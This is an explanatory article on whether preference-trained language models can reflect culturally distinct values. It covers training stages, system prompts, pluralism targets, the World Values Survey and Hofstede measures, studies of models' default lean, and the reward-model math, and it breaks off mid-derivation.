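# Can preference-aligned language models reflect culturally distinct values? Training, system prompts and their limits

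## What would it mean for a model to reflect a population's values?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text is likely to come next. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of writing, then on judgements about which answers are better, and offer the same model to users in most countries. Those users disagree about religion, family, authority and much else. Cultural alignment is the usual name for attempts to make a model's answers fit its users' values, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what "fit" would mean.

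Ordinary requests raise the problem as readily as political ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith as a source of strength, while others would want a secular reply about how healing takes time. Both replies are kind, and neither gets a fact wrong. The message doesn't indicate which one the user would prefer, but the model still has to answer. A model's default values are the ones its replies express when nobody has named a culture.

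### From raw text to an assistant

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and an algorithm changes the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Most companies publish little about how they do this, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a useful example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on long documents. These stages took about 47 of the roughly 56 days spent training the larger model, and everything afterwards took only about nine.

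Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that the pretraining objective encourages a model to give each answer about as often as that answer appears in the training text. So a raw model does reflect a population of sorts, the people who wrote the text, weighted by how much they wrote. However, *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that models at this stage complete text and do not yet follow instructions. Given the message about a loss, such a model might continue writing as the mourner.

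Two further kinds of training turn it into something that answers. The classic description comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and proceeded as follows:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the model learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it used about 13,000 prompts.
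2. The contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, for about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 more prompts with no human involved. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

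Steps two and three make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference optimisation. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights straight from the comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. In newer models, even that group can be hard to identify. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then a stage of reinforcement learning that relies heavily on answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes where its DPO pairs came from. In 125,000 of them, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote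 the "preferred" answer and a far smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the "rejected" answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged another batch. "Preference" here largely means a rule of thumb that bigger models write better answers, and no population expressed the preferences in those 125,000 pairs.

### What a prompt can change

The company or developer running a model can also leave its weights unchanged and write a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation. They might use it to tell the model that most of its users are observant Catholics, or to have it avoid religious language. Researchers use the term "cultural prompting" for instructing a model to answer as a person from a named country or group would.

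A little notation keeps the two remedies apart. Write the model's behaviour as

p(y | x, s; θ)

the probability of answer y, given the user's message x and the system prompt s, for a model with weights θ. The model builds y token by token, so this is a product of many small predictions, each of which depends on s, on x and on the tokens already written. Training replaces θ with a new θ′, and the change then affects every conversation, including those that have nothing to do with culture. Writing a prompt replaces s with s′ and leaves θ exactly as it was. Delete the prompt and the old behaviour returns.

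This makes prompts easy to change and undo, and it lets one model serve both Brazilian and Indian audiences. It also limits what prompts can do. The text in s can supply facts and instructions, but how the model interprets that text and how closely it follows instructions depend on θ, which is learned in training. Training and prompting are therefore less independent than the notation suggests.

In an early comparison of training and prompting, Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the trained 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. The figure fell to about 71 per cent when GPT-3 got a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions, so prompting closed less than half of the gap. The comparison is old, concerns general helpfulness, and used a base model with no instruction training, which is about the least favourable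 case for a prompt. It is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would respond to being told about a culture.

### What the studies mean by values and culture

In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, the social psychologist Geert Hofstede defines culture as a "collective programming of the mind" that sets one group apart from others. He places values at its core and describes them as strong feelings with a plus and a minus pole, such as decent against indecent. He says people acquire them mostly as children and often cannot articulate them, so researchers have to infer them from what people do, including how they answer questionnaires.

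*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found none that explicitly defined culture. The papers instead measured stand-ins for it. Some were demographic, most often region (37 of 90 papers), language (35) or both (17). Others were topics on which cultures differ, such as food, etiquette, or emotions and values.

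Adilazuarda and colleagues also borrow anthropology's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description reports from outside what people of a certain kind believe or do, while a thick one adds how those people understand it themselves. For example, "People in this country turn to religion when they grieve" is a thin description. A thick one would cover what prayer does for the bereaved and when a stranger's mention of God would be presumptuous. Survey data are inherently thin, so a model that matches them perfectly could still write a tactless condolence message.

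Treating each country as a single culture hides measurable variation within it. *Does Country Equate with Culture* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. This means that people from countries with very different averages still overlap considerably. If one country's average on some value is one standard deviation above the mean of all country averages, another's is one standard deviation below, and scores within each follow a bell curve, a random person from the lower-scoring country will outscore a random person from the higher-scoring one about one time in four.

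Taras and colleagues acknowledge a case for using countries, since schools, laws and media tend to follow national borders and many economic statistics exist only at that level. Their counterarguments are migration, international media and borders that colonial administrators drew for convenience, as the British did in Nigeria in 1914. Some of the 80 per cent must also be noise, because people answer questionnaires carelessly or differently from one day to the next, which counts as variation between individuals. Even allowing generously for that, a country's average is a weak guide to any one of its citizens. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to talk about the cultures of professions or social classes.

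Language model researchers know this but mostly use countries anyway, because the data are organized by country. *CuBEs* (2026), a recent set of culturally situated tests, also uses countries and acknowledges that a single regional baseline risks hiding differences of class, gender, religion and ethnicity.

### The scales

The main source of data is the World Values Survey (WVS), which a network of social scientists has run in waves since 1981 in almost 100 countries. According to WVS Indonesia, interviewers mostly question people face to face at home, and each national sample must represent at least 95 per cent of the population. The merged file of the WVS and its European sister survey holds more than 156,000 interviews from 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Nearly all of them date from 2017 to 2022. A new wave began in January 2024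 and runs until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*, so studies that use the published file compare current models with answers that are several years old.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived two axes from these surveys, which account for more than 70 per cent of the differences between countries on ten chosen indicators. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and chiefly tracks the importance of religion, along with deference to authority and national pride. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. The Inglehart–Welzel map plots each country's average on both axes.

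The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the movement of richer societies towards the secular, self-expressive corner as an "emancipatory moral progression", so the map is less neutral than it looks. A researcher can still use its axes to measure where a model sits without accepting that one corner is better.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same axes to chatbot replies. On the religious axis, a secular-rational reply scores 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. Averaging these scores over many prompts gives a position for a person, based on the replies they chose, or for a model, based on the replies it wrote. This measure is close to what matters when people use chatbots, but it differs from what the WVS records. A devout person, for example, might well prefer that a chatbot not discuss God.

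Hofstede's scales have another origin. In the 1970s he analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires from employees of IBM in 40 countries. The current version scores countries from 0 to 100 on six dimensions:

- power distance, which concerns how a society handles inequality
- uncertainty avoidance, its level of stress about an unknown future
- individualism versus collectivism
- masculinity versus femininity, which concerns how it divides emotional roles between men and women
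- long-term versus short-term orientation
- indulgence versus restraint

Hofstede first tried to analyse the data person by person, but found that the answers made much more sense as country averages. Answers that correlate across countries usually do not correlate across individuals, and sometimes the correlation reverses. Applying a country's score to an individual is a mistake called the ecological fallacy. A system prompt that tells a model to answer as an individual from a country with an individualism score of 20 encourages this mistake.

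### Knowing a culture's values and expressing them

A model might answer a grieving person in secular terms because it has little information about religious mourning, or because it has the information but does not use it unless asked. Missing information has to come from new training or a detailed prompt, while a short instruction might be enough to get the model to use information it already has.

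Zhang and colleagues take the second view of the models they tested. Their main evidence is that when they asked a single model for four replies representing "diverse values", without listing any, it produced traditional replies far more often than in ordinary sampling. Research on models' internal activity gives weaker support for the same view. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Google's Gemma-2-9B to predict which of 22 countries a statement about cultural practice belonged to. Their accuracy was modest but far above the 4.5 per cent expected by chance. However, the model may not use the information the classifiers detected when it writes.

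*The Culture Within* (2026) offers a more direct test. It takes social norms from published profiles of 75 countries and builds an everyday scenario around each, with two options, one of which follows the norm. Given only the country's name, the models picked that option between 58 and 87 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When the prompt also included the norm, they picked it between 93 and 98 per cent of the time. So the models could apply a norm they were given, but did not reliably identify it from the country's name alone.

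*The Culture Within* also tested prompts that stated the opposite of the documented norm. Agreement with the documented norm then dropped to between 16 and 44 per cent. Whoever writes the prompt can evidently override what a model has learned about a country.

Models' information about different societies is also incomplete. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates of norms in different societies with survey results, over 150 scenarios. The estimates varied between societies only about half as much as the survey answers did (47 to 54 per cent, after correcting for sampling noise). Even a model whose answers fully reflected its estimates would therefore make societies look more alike than they are.

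### Three things "reflecting" could mean

Suppose a model had all the knowledge it needed. It would still need a target, and Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three. Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, asks a model to present every reasonable answer to a question. Steerable pluralism asks it to adopt a named perspective faithfully on request. Distributional pluralism asks it to give each answer as often as a particular population would. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this last condition as

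P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where M is the model, H the humans, and g the group whose answers serve as the reference.

Return to the message about a loss, and imagine a population in which 60 per cent of people would want the religious reply and 40 per cent the secular one. The correct output depends on the target:

- Under Overton pluralism, it is one reply that offers both kinds of comfort. The 60/40 split hardly matters, and the reply could be the same at 70/30.
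- Under steerable pluralism, it is the religious reply every time the prompt describes a religious user and the secular reply every time it describes a secular one. If the prompt names no perspective, this target does not settle what is correct.
- Under distributional pluralism, it is a religious reply in about 60 of every 100 conversations and a secular one in about 40.

A model that meets one standard can still fail others badly. For example, a model that always gives the religious reply responds perfectly to a prompt that describes a religious user, but it leaves out a reasonable answer and misses the population's distribution by 40 percentage points.

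Matching the distribution serves individual mourners rather poorly, though it sounds the most democratic of the three. If the model picks its reply at random in the right proportions, the chance that a random user gets the kind they wanted is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. Always giving the religious reply would satisfy 60 per cent of users but never the other 40 per cent. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for jobs that need the spread of answers, such as simulating a population or piloting a survey. A model that adopts the perspective a particular mourner wants serves that person better than either approach.

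Cultural prompting usually names a country, but "Answer as a person from this country would" has no single faithful answer when the country splits 60/40. Sorensen and colleagues note that disagreement returns when the perspective is that of a whole population. A model might give the majority's reply each time or vary its replies in proportion to the split, and a test that scores one of these as correct will mark down the other. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis that builds a benchmark on the WVS, Johnson (2026) argues for recording the distribution of a model's answers instead of a single verdict, which at least makes the difference visible.

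Each target has problems. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision produces false balance. Steering towards a broadly defined group risks stereotyping its members. Matching a population's distribution of opinions reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and for most open-ended requests nobody has collected data on how people's answers are distributed.

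Research is also spread unevenly across the three kinds of pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by target and by reference group, counting a paper more than once if it tested several combinations. They counted 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and four for Overton. None of the four Overton entries tested whether a model covers the range of views within a named country. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), one of the newer attempts at Overton pluralism, trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined a general model with several community-specific ones.

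Whichever target a developer picks, they still need to state the reference group, and a model that matches a population well overall can match the groups within it badly. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second choose option A. A model that swaps these two figures still gives the correct figure of 50 per cent for the whole population, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

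## Whose values do models express when no culture is named, and how sure is the measurement?

Most people don't tell a chatbot which culture to answer for, so they get its default values. Researchers have usually tried to measure these by giving models questionnaires. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues published GlobalOpinionQA, an early collection of questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research polls, along with the answers people gave in different countries. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and see which country's answers are closest to the model's.

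Such tests have mostly placed models near rich Western countries. Tao and colleagues (2024) found OpenAI's GPT models close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) put GPT-5 less than half as far from the United States as from any of the five other countries it compared. However, the tests use questions that people rarely ask a chatbot, such as how proud it is of its nationality, and the answers may reveal little about how a model would help with a task like writing a eulogy.

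### The five-country survey

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested models on 60 everyday requests, including "Who were the Normans?", "Help me talk to my mom" and one for a wedding toast to a groom the user once dated. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote short replies to each request. The researchers picked three, one from each end of a value dimension and a balanced one in between, and added a fourth that Llama had written with no instruction about values. For about 70 per cent of the requests, the dimension was one of the two Inglehart–Welzel axes. They favoured these axes because people had differed most on them in a pilot with about 200 participants per country, who could also write the reply they would have liked.

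The polling company YouGov then recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matching each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each person read 20 of the requests and chose the best of the four replies to each. Participants in India could read in Hindi or English, and about half chose each language. Each person's choices determined their position on both axes, on the 0-to-1 scale introduced earlier.

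People within every country disagreed widely. Scores clustered around the balanced midpoint, but substantial numbers of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. More surprisingly, the five countries looked much alike. Social scientists use these axes because they separate countries so well, but they did not separate Brazilians from French people choosing the best chatbot reply. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the subject matter explains this. The WVS covers God, abortion and national pride, whereas their requests concerned things like writing, travel and public speaking. If they are right, a country's place on the map is usually a poor guide to what its people want from a chatbot, which would weaken any test that scores a model by its distance from that place.

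The models varied much less than the people did. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the largest Llama, and collected 20 free-form replies per request from each. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared every reply with the balanced one that people had seen and judged which was more secular, or more self-expressive. On replies that the researchers had already labelled, its judgements matched the labels 80 to 84 per cent of the time for secularism and 88 to 91 per cent for self-expression.

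In English, nearly all the models landed in the secular, self-expressive quadrant. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' scores matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. To get this figure, they took the lowest score that any model had on each axis and counted the people who were at or above both:

share = proportion of people i with aᵢ ≥ min(aₘ) and bᵢ ≥ min(bₘ)

Here a and b are the scores on the two axes, and m runs over the models. The remaining 59 per cent of people scored below every model on at least one axis.

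The study did not measure what share of model replies people would like, so someone among the 59 per cent might be content with most of what a model writes. The figure also depends on how the researchers did the scoring, which could make it too high or too low. The least secular and least self-expressive models set the boundary, so a typical model on its own would cover fewer than 41 per cent of people. On the other hand, a person who picked a balanced reply scored 0.5, while a model whose reply was only slightly more secular than the balanced one scored 1, because the judge almost always had to pick a side. This makes a mild lean look like a strong one. The main analysis also left out every case where a person chose Llama's default reply, so it missed the times when people liked what a model writes anyway. The direction of the lean is convincing, but the exact percentage could easily have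 come out differently.

Zhang and colleagues found that raising a model's temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its most probable next token, did not reliably widen the range of values it expressed. With the temperature at 1, they drew replies in sets of four. On average, only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional reply, and 30 per cent contained one that expressed survival values.

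Language made more difference. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models scattered a little more but mostly stayed in the same quadrant. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked in English to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity, but when asked in Hindi it wrote about accuracy, saving time and removing economic barriers.

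*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found something similar with a different method. It translated models' non-English answers into English and had another model guess which culture each one reflected. The language of the question affected which culture the answer seemed to reflect. This shift may not be useful cultural adaptation, because the Indian participants in the Meta survey had preferences much like everyone else's. A model that gives more traditional answers in Hindi may be following what people tend to write about in Hindi, which could differ from what Hindi speakers want from a chatbot.

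### Which countries models choose

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, studied defaults by telling the model to choose which place to describe. They wrote 1,320 questions about culture with the location left blank and translated them into 24 languages. The questions covered topics such as daily meals, traditional dances, political protests and the values that shape family life. GPT-4o mini then extracted the countries from each answer, and a manual check of 264 answers found it about 98 per cent accurate.

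The eight models tested included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. They chose a country where the language of the question is official between 43 per cent of the time (Cohere's Command R) and 78 per cent (GPT-4o mini). When asked in Hindi, the models chose India in 70 per cent of their answers, which fits the shift that Zhang and colleagues saw.

When the models named places further afield, they favored the same few. Five of the eight models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and Gemini named the two equally often. Even in English, Japan had more mentions than the United States (2,893 versus 2,028). Japan dropped to third or fourth only for politics and history. The models also named a wider range of places in languages with more text. English questions led to 157 different places and Amharic questions to 38, and across all 24 languages the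 number of places correlated strongly (0.84) with the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

Models' tendency to choose Japan is compatible with the American lean that other studies report, because the two findings are about different things. When a model could describe any family meals and describes Japanese ones, that shows what it treats as a good example of culture. The same model may still give secular and self-expressive advice to someone who asks about a family quarrel.

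Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also looked for the stage of training at which models' choice of countries narrows. They compared 12 open models before and after instruction training using normalised entropy, which is 1 when a model mentions every country equally often and 0 when it mentions only one. Entropy fell for 11 of the 12 models, including Llama-3.1-8B, where it dropped from 0.78 to 0.66. It rose very slightly for Gemma-2-9B.

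Instruction training narrowed the answers in the sense that models named the United States and Japan much more often, but the number of different countries they mentioned usually went up. The count rose for 10 of the 12 models, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 109 places to 174. A single question would therefore be more likely to get one of those two countries, even though hundreds of questions would eventually turn up a wider range than before training.

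The Olmo models' intermediate versions are public, so their training stages can be compared. In all four models that the researchers tested, most of the fall in evenness came during SFT, before the preference optimisation that is often blamed for making models uniform. In the smaller OLMo 2, evenness dropped from 0.84 to 0.63 during SFT and barely changed through the rest of training. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) similarly argues that training data devoted to reasoning, coding and alignment crowd out cultural content. The comparison covered only English, though, and some of the gap between raw and trained models may reflect differences in how they handle prompts.

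### Newer models

Most of the models above come from 2024 and 2025. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* tests the defaults of three models released in 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and of the older GPT-5. The models rated the appropriateness of 150 everyday scenarios, such as kissing or reading a newspaper in various settings, on a scale from -2.5 to 2.5. They did this once with no society named and once for each of 90 societies.

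When no society was named, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was second closest. The average gap was only 0.11 to 0.20 points, and Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also close. The American ratings were not typical of the world. When societies were ranked by how close their ratings came to the average of the others, the United States was between 40th and 81st out of 90. A default to the middle of the world therefore would not explain this pattern.

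When the models' default ratings are compared with real people's survey answers from the same 90 societies, however, the United States ranks anywhere from 4th to 24th closest. So the defaults resemble the models' portrayal of American norms more than the norms Americans reported. The survey samples were not nationally representative, and about 70 per cent of respondents were students, so the exact ranks could change. Still, "American values" may be a misleading name for what these models express, since those values may not quite fit even an American user.

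*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tests four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on ten WVS items, but it names a country, so it measures each model's picture of that country rather than its default values. Answers given for a named country can differ a lot from those given when no country is named. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked ten older models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The results for all the countries were close together, near the middle of most of Hofstede's scales.

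### Three assumptions behind the questionnaires

A questionnaire works on people because their answers are fairly steady and hang together. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked whether this holds for models. They identified three assumptions in earlier studies:

- Stability: a model's cultural leaning belongs to the model and does not depend on how the researcher lays out the test.
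- Extrapolation: a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model take on the outlook of a particular culture.

They tested these on five models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

A stability experiment gave each model 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the answer options or by asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two teams could therefore give the same model the same questionnaire, lay it out differently and conclude that it resembles different countries. People's answers also depend on how a questionnaire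 is presented, but the experiment had no human comparison, so it shows that models' answers are unstable without showing whether they are less stable than people's.

A second test of stability had models rate job application letters instead of asking them directly about values. GPT-4o rewrote 100 letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, producing two versions with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The models then rated the pairs as if choosing whom to hire. Khan and colleagues varied details that should matter little, including the number of points on the rating scale and whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Asking for a written explanation before the rating had the largest effect. It shifted ratings strongly on long-term versus short-term orientation but barely on power distance.

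To test extrapolation, the researchers had the models fill in Hofstede's 24-question survey on behalf of 65 countries. They sorted the countries into clusters using all six dimensions, then repeated the sorting with every smaller selection of dimensions. Clusters based on only a few dimensions resembled the six-dimension clusters little more than random ones would, which suggests that a few dimensions don't predict the rest.

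This result is weaker evidence of a flaw in the models, because the scores of real countries showed the same pattern. In data from both people and models, knowing that a society is individualist reveals little about its attitude to uncertainty. Each model also answered for a different set of 13 countries, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the models. Even so, a study that measures only one or two dimensions should not be used to assign a model to a culture.

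To test steerability, Khan and colleagues prompted each model to answer the GlobalOpinionQA questions as people from each of the 15 countries would, using a published prompt and one that software had optimised with real survey answers as examples. They then calculated the ratio of the distance between the models' answers and the human ones to the distance between countries. It was 6.14 with the published prompt and 1.94 with the optimised one. By this measure, Japan's answers would be closer to Nigeria's than those of a model prompted to answer as Nigerians. Some of the gap probably comes from the method, because a country's score averages over many people and so tends to be moderate, while a model picks a single option for each question and can easily land at an extreme.

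A model's apparent values can depend on whether the test offers a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices between two outcomes and reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and they also got a ranking of nationalities. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison and the ranking disappeared. The experiment doesn't show which result reflects the model's values, because GPT-4o may have chosen the midpoint out of a belief that all lives count equally or out of a habit of avoiding sensitive questions.

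### Noise and refusals

Khan and colleagues showed that the instruments give unstable results. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to measure this instability and compare it with the differences that researchers want to detect. They put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to 12 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

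They asked every question under 30 different system prompts. These combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of telling the model to answer as a human being, such as "an average person" or "a typical individual". None of them named a country. Separately, they repeated one prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which of the probable tokens a model picks. From this they computed a noise-to-signal ratio for each model m and question q:

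NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers when only the random seed changes, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models.

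Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.5 across seeds and by 1.0 across prompts, while the models' averages differ by 1.2. The ratio of the model's own variation to the difference between models is (0.5 + 1.0) / 1.2, or 1.25, so someone who asked the question only once could not tell whether this model differs from the others.

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42 per cent) and exceeded 2 in 14 of them. Abortion was the least reliable topic. Larger commercial models were not always steadier. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but on only two for GPT-4o mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fairly steady overall, but 25 of 29 alternative prompts changed its usual answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries, but moved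 Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

The count of 49 is probably too high. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise together and call the sum a conservative upper bound, but a higher noise estimate makes it easier to cross the threshold, which is the opposite of conservative here. If the two sources are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example above, this gives 1.12 instead of 1.5 and lowers the ratio from 1.25 to 0.93, below the threshold. The study errs in the other direction for Claude, recording its seed noise as zero because Anthropic's interface offers no way to set the seed.

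The ratio's denominator contains the spread between models, not the spread between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, a tiny effect of wording would push the ratio above 1, even if that answer were far from what people say in Egypt or Vietnam. A high ratio therefore means that the test cannot distinguish one model from another, but it does not show whether the models as a group differ from a human population.

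Llama-3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one about national pride. These refusals leave 117 pairs instead of 120. Neither model has a position on the map, because that requires answers to all ten questions. Recording refusals as answers with no variation would have made both models look perfectly steady on the questions they refused.

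These gaps also aren't random, because safety training teaches models to avoid homosexuality, abortion and the nation, and attitudes to these topics are among those that most distinguish cultures on the map. Dropping the refused questions therefore loses much of what the map was meant to measure. Rewording them doesn't necessarily help. AceGPT tended not to say how important God is, so Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead. This was the noisiest question in the set, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95.

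### Which findings hold up

The lean towards self-expression holds despite all of this. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in its self-expressive half under the neutral tone, including those from China and France. If each model had landed in either half by chance, all ten would fall in the same half about once in 500 attempts, although models trained on similar data are not really independent. Nguyen and Ahmad say the lean may come from their short English questionnaire. The Meta survey makes that less likely, since it found the same lean in free-form replies to ordinary requests, and in several languages.

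The evidence for a secular lean is weaker. The lean is clear in the Meta survey, but four of Nguyen and Ahmad's ten models fell on the traditional side of the map, including GPT-4o mini and Mistral-7B. Khan and colleagues note that the GPT models in Tao and colleagues' study also varied considerably on this axis, although they agreed on self-expression. The type of test may explain the difference. In conversation, a reply about stage fright that never mentions religion counts as more secular than one that suggests prayer, and most chatbots leave religion out. On a questionnaire, models have to rate how important God is. They could easily seem secular in conversation because they don't mention religion, and much less so when they have to answer a question about it.

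Claims about a model's exact position, such as that it sits closer to Sweden than another model or that a new version has moved half a unit towards Latin America, need far more evidence than a single run of ten questions. Averaging over many prompts removes some of the noise, but it does not remove the effect of a friendly or combative tone, which tends to push models in a particular direction. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend that researchers fix their system prompt in advance, test at least one alternative and publish the uncertainty for every question. The same standard applies to attempts to change a model's values. If a prompt that names a culture moves a model by two units on the map, the researcher still has to show that a change of tone would not have moved it as far.

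## Why does ordinary preference training favour one set of values?

Preference optimisation is supposed to make a model answer the way people want, but people want different things. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within all five countries they surveyed. Trained models nevertheless mostly give one kind of answer.

Ordinary preference training favours one set of values partly because it combines everyone's choices into a single score, then makes the top-scoring answer far more common than its support among raters would justify. Raters also choose from a short list of model-written answers that are often nearly identical. And an earlier stage of training has usually settled the model's stance on most topics before preference training begins.

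### From many raters to one answer

Reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, the reward r, and that the chance of someone choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 per cent chance. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula for these probabilities has no term for who made each choice. *PEBS* (2026), a workshop paper on how raters use scoring scales differently, describes the standard method as ignoring which annotator made each choice and fitting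 one reward to everybody's pooled choices.

Take the message "I'm struggling with a loss" again, with one secular and one religious reply. Suppose 70 per cent of raters choose the secular reply nine times in ten, and the other 30 per cent choose the religious reply nine times in ten. The secular reply's share of all the choices is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The best-fitting reward gap is the one for which the Bradley–Terry formula returns 0.66. That is ln(0.66/0.34), which also happens to be about 0.66.

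This gap doesn't match any rater's preferences. People in the larger group choose as if the gap were 2.2 in favour of the secular reply, and people in the smaller group choose as if it were 2.2 in favour of the other reply. The gap would be the same if everyone mildly preferred the secular reply and chose it 66 per cent of the time. Developers can't easily separate the groups afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs don't reveal the mix of raters who made them, and that identifying the mix requires rankings of three or more responses.

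The next step uses the rewards to change the language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual objective. Training should make the average reward as high as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood after SFT:

maximise Σ p(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ p(y | x) ln[ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ]

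Both sums run over all possible answers y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is only reliable for answers like those it was trained on, and because a language model trained without it may end up repeating one high-scoring answer.

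To find the best p, set the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. The result is that r(x, y) − β ln[ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ] must be the same for every answer, which rearranges to

p(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

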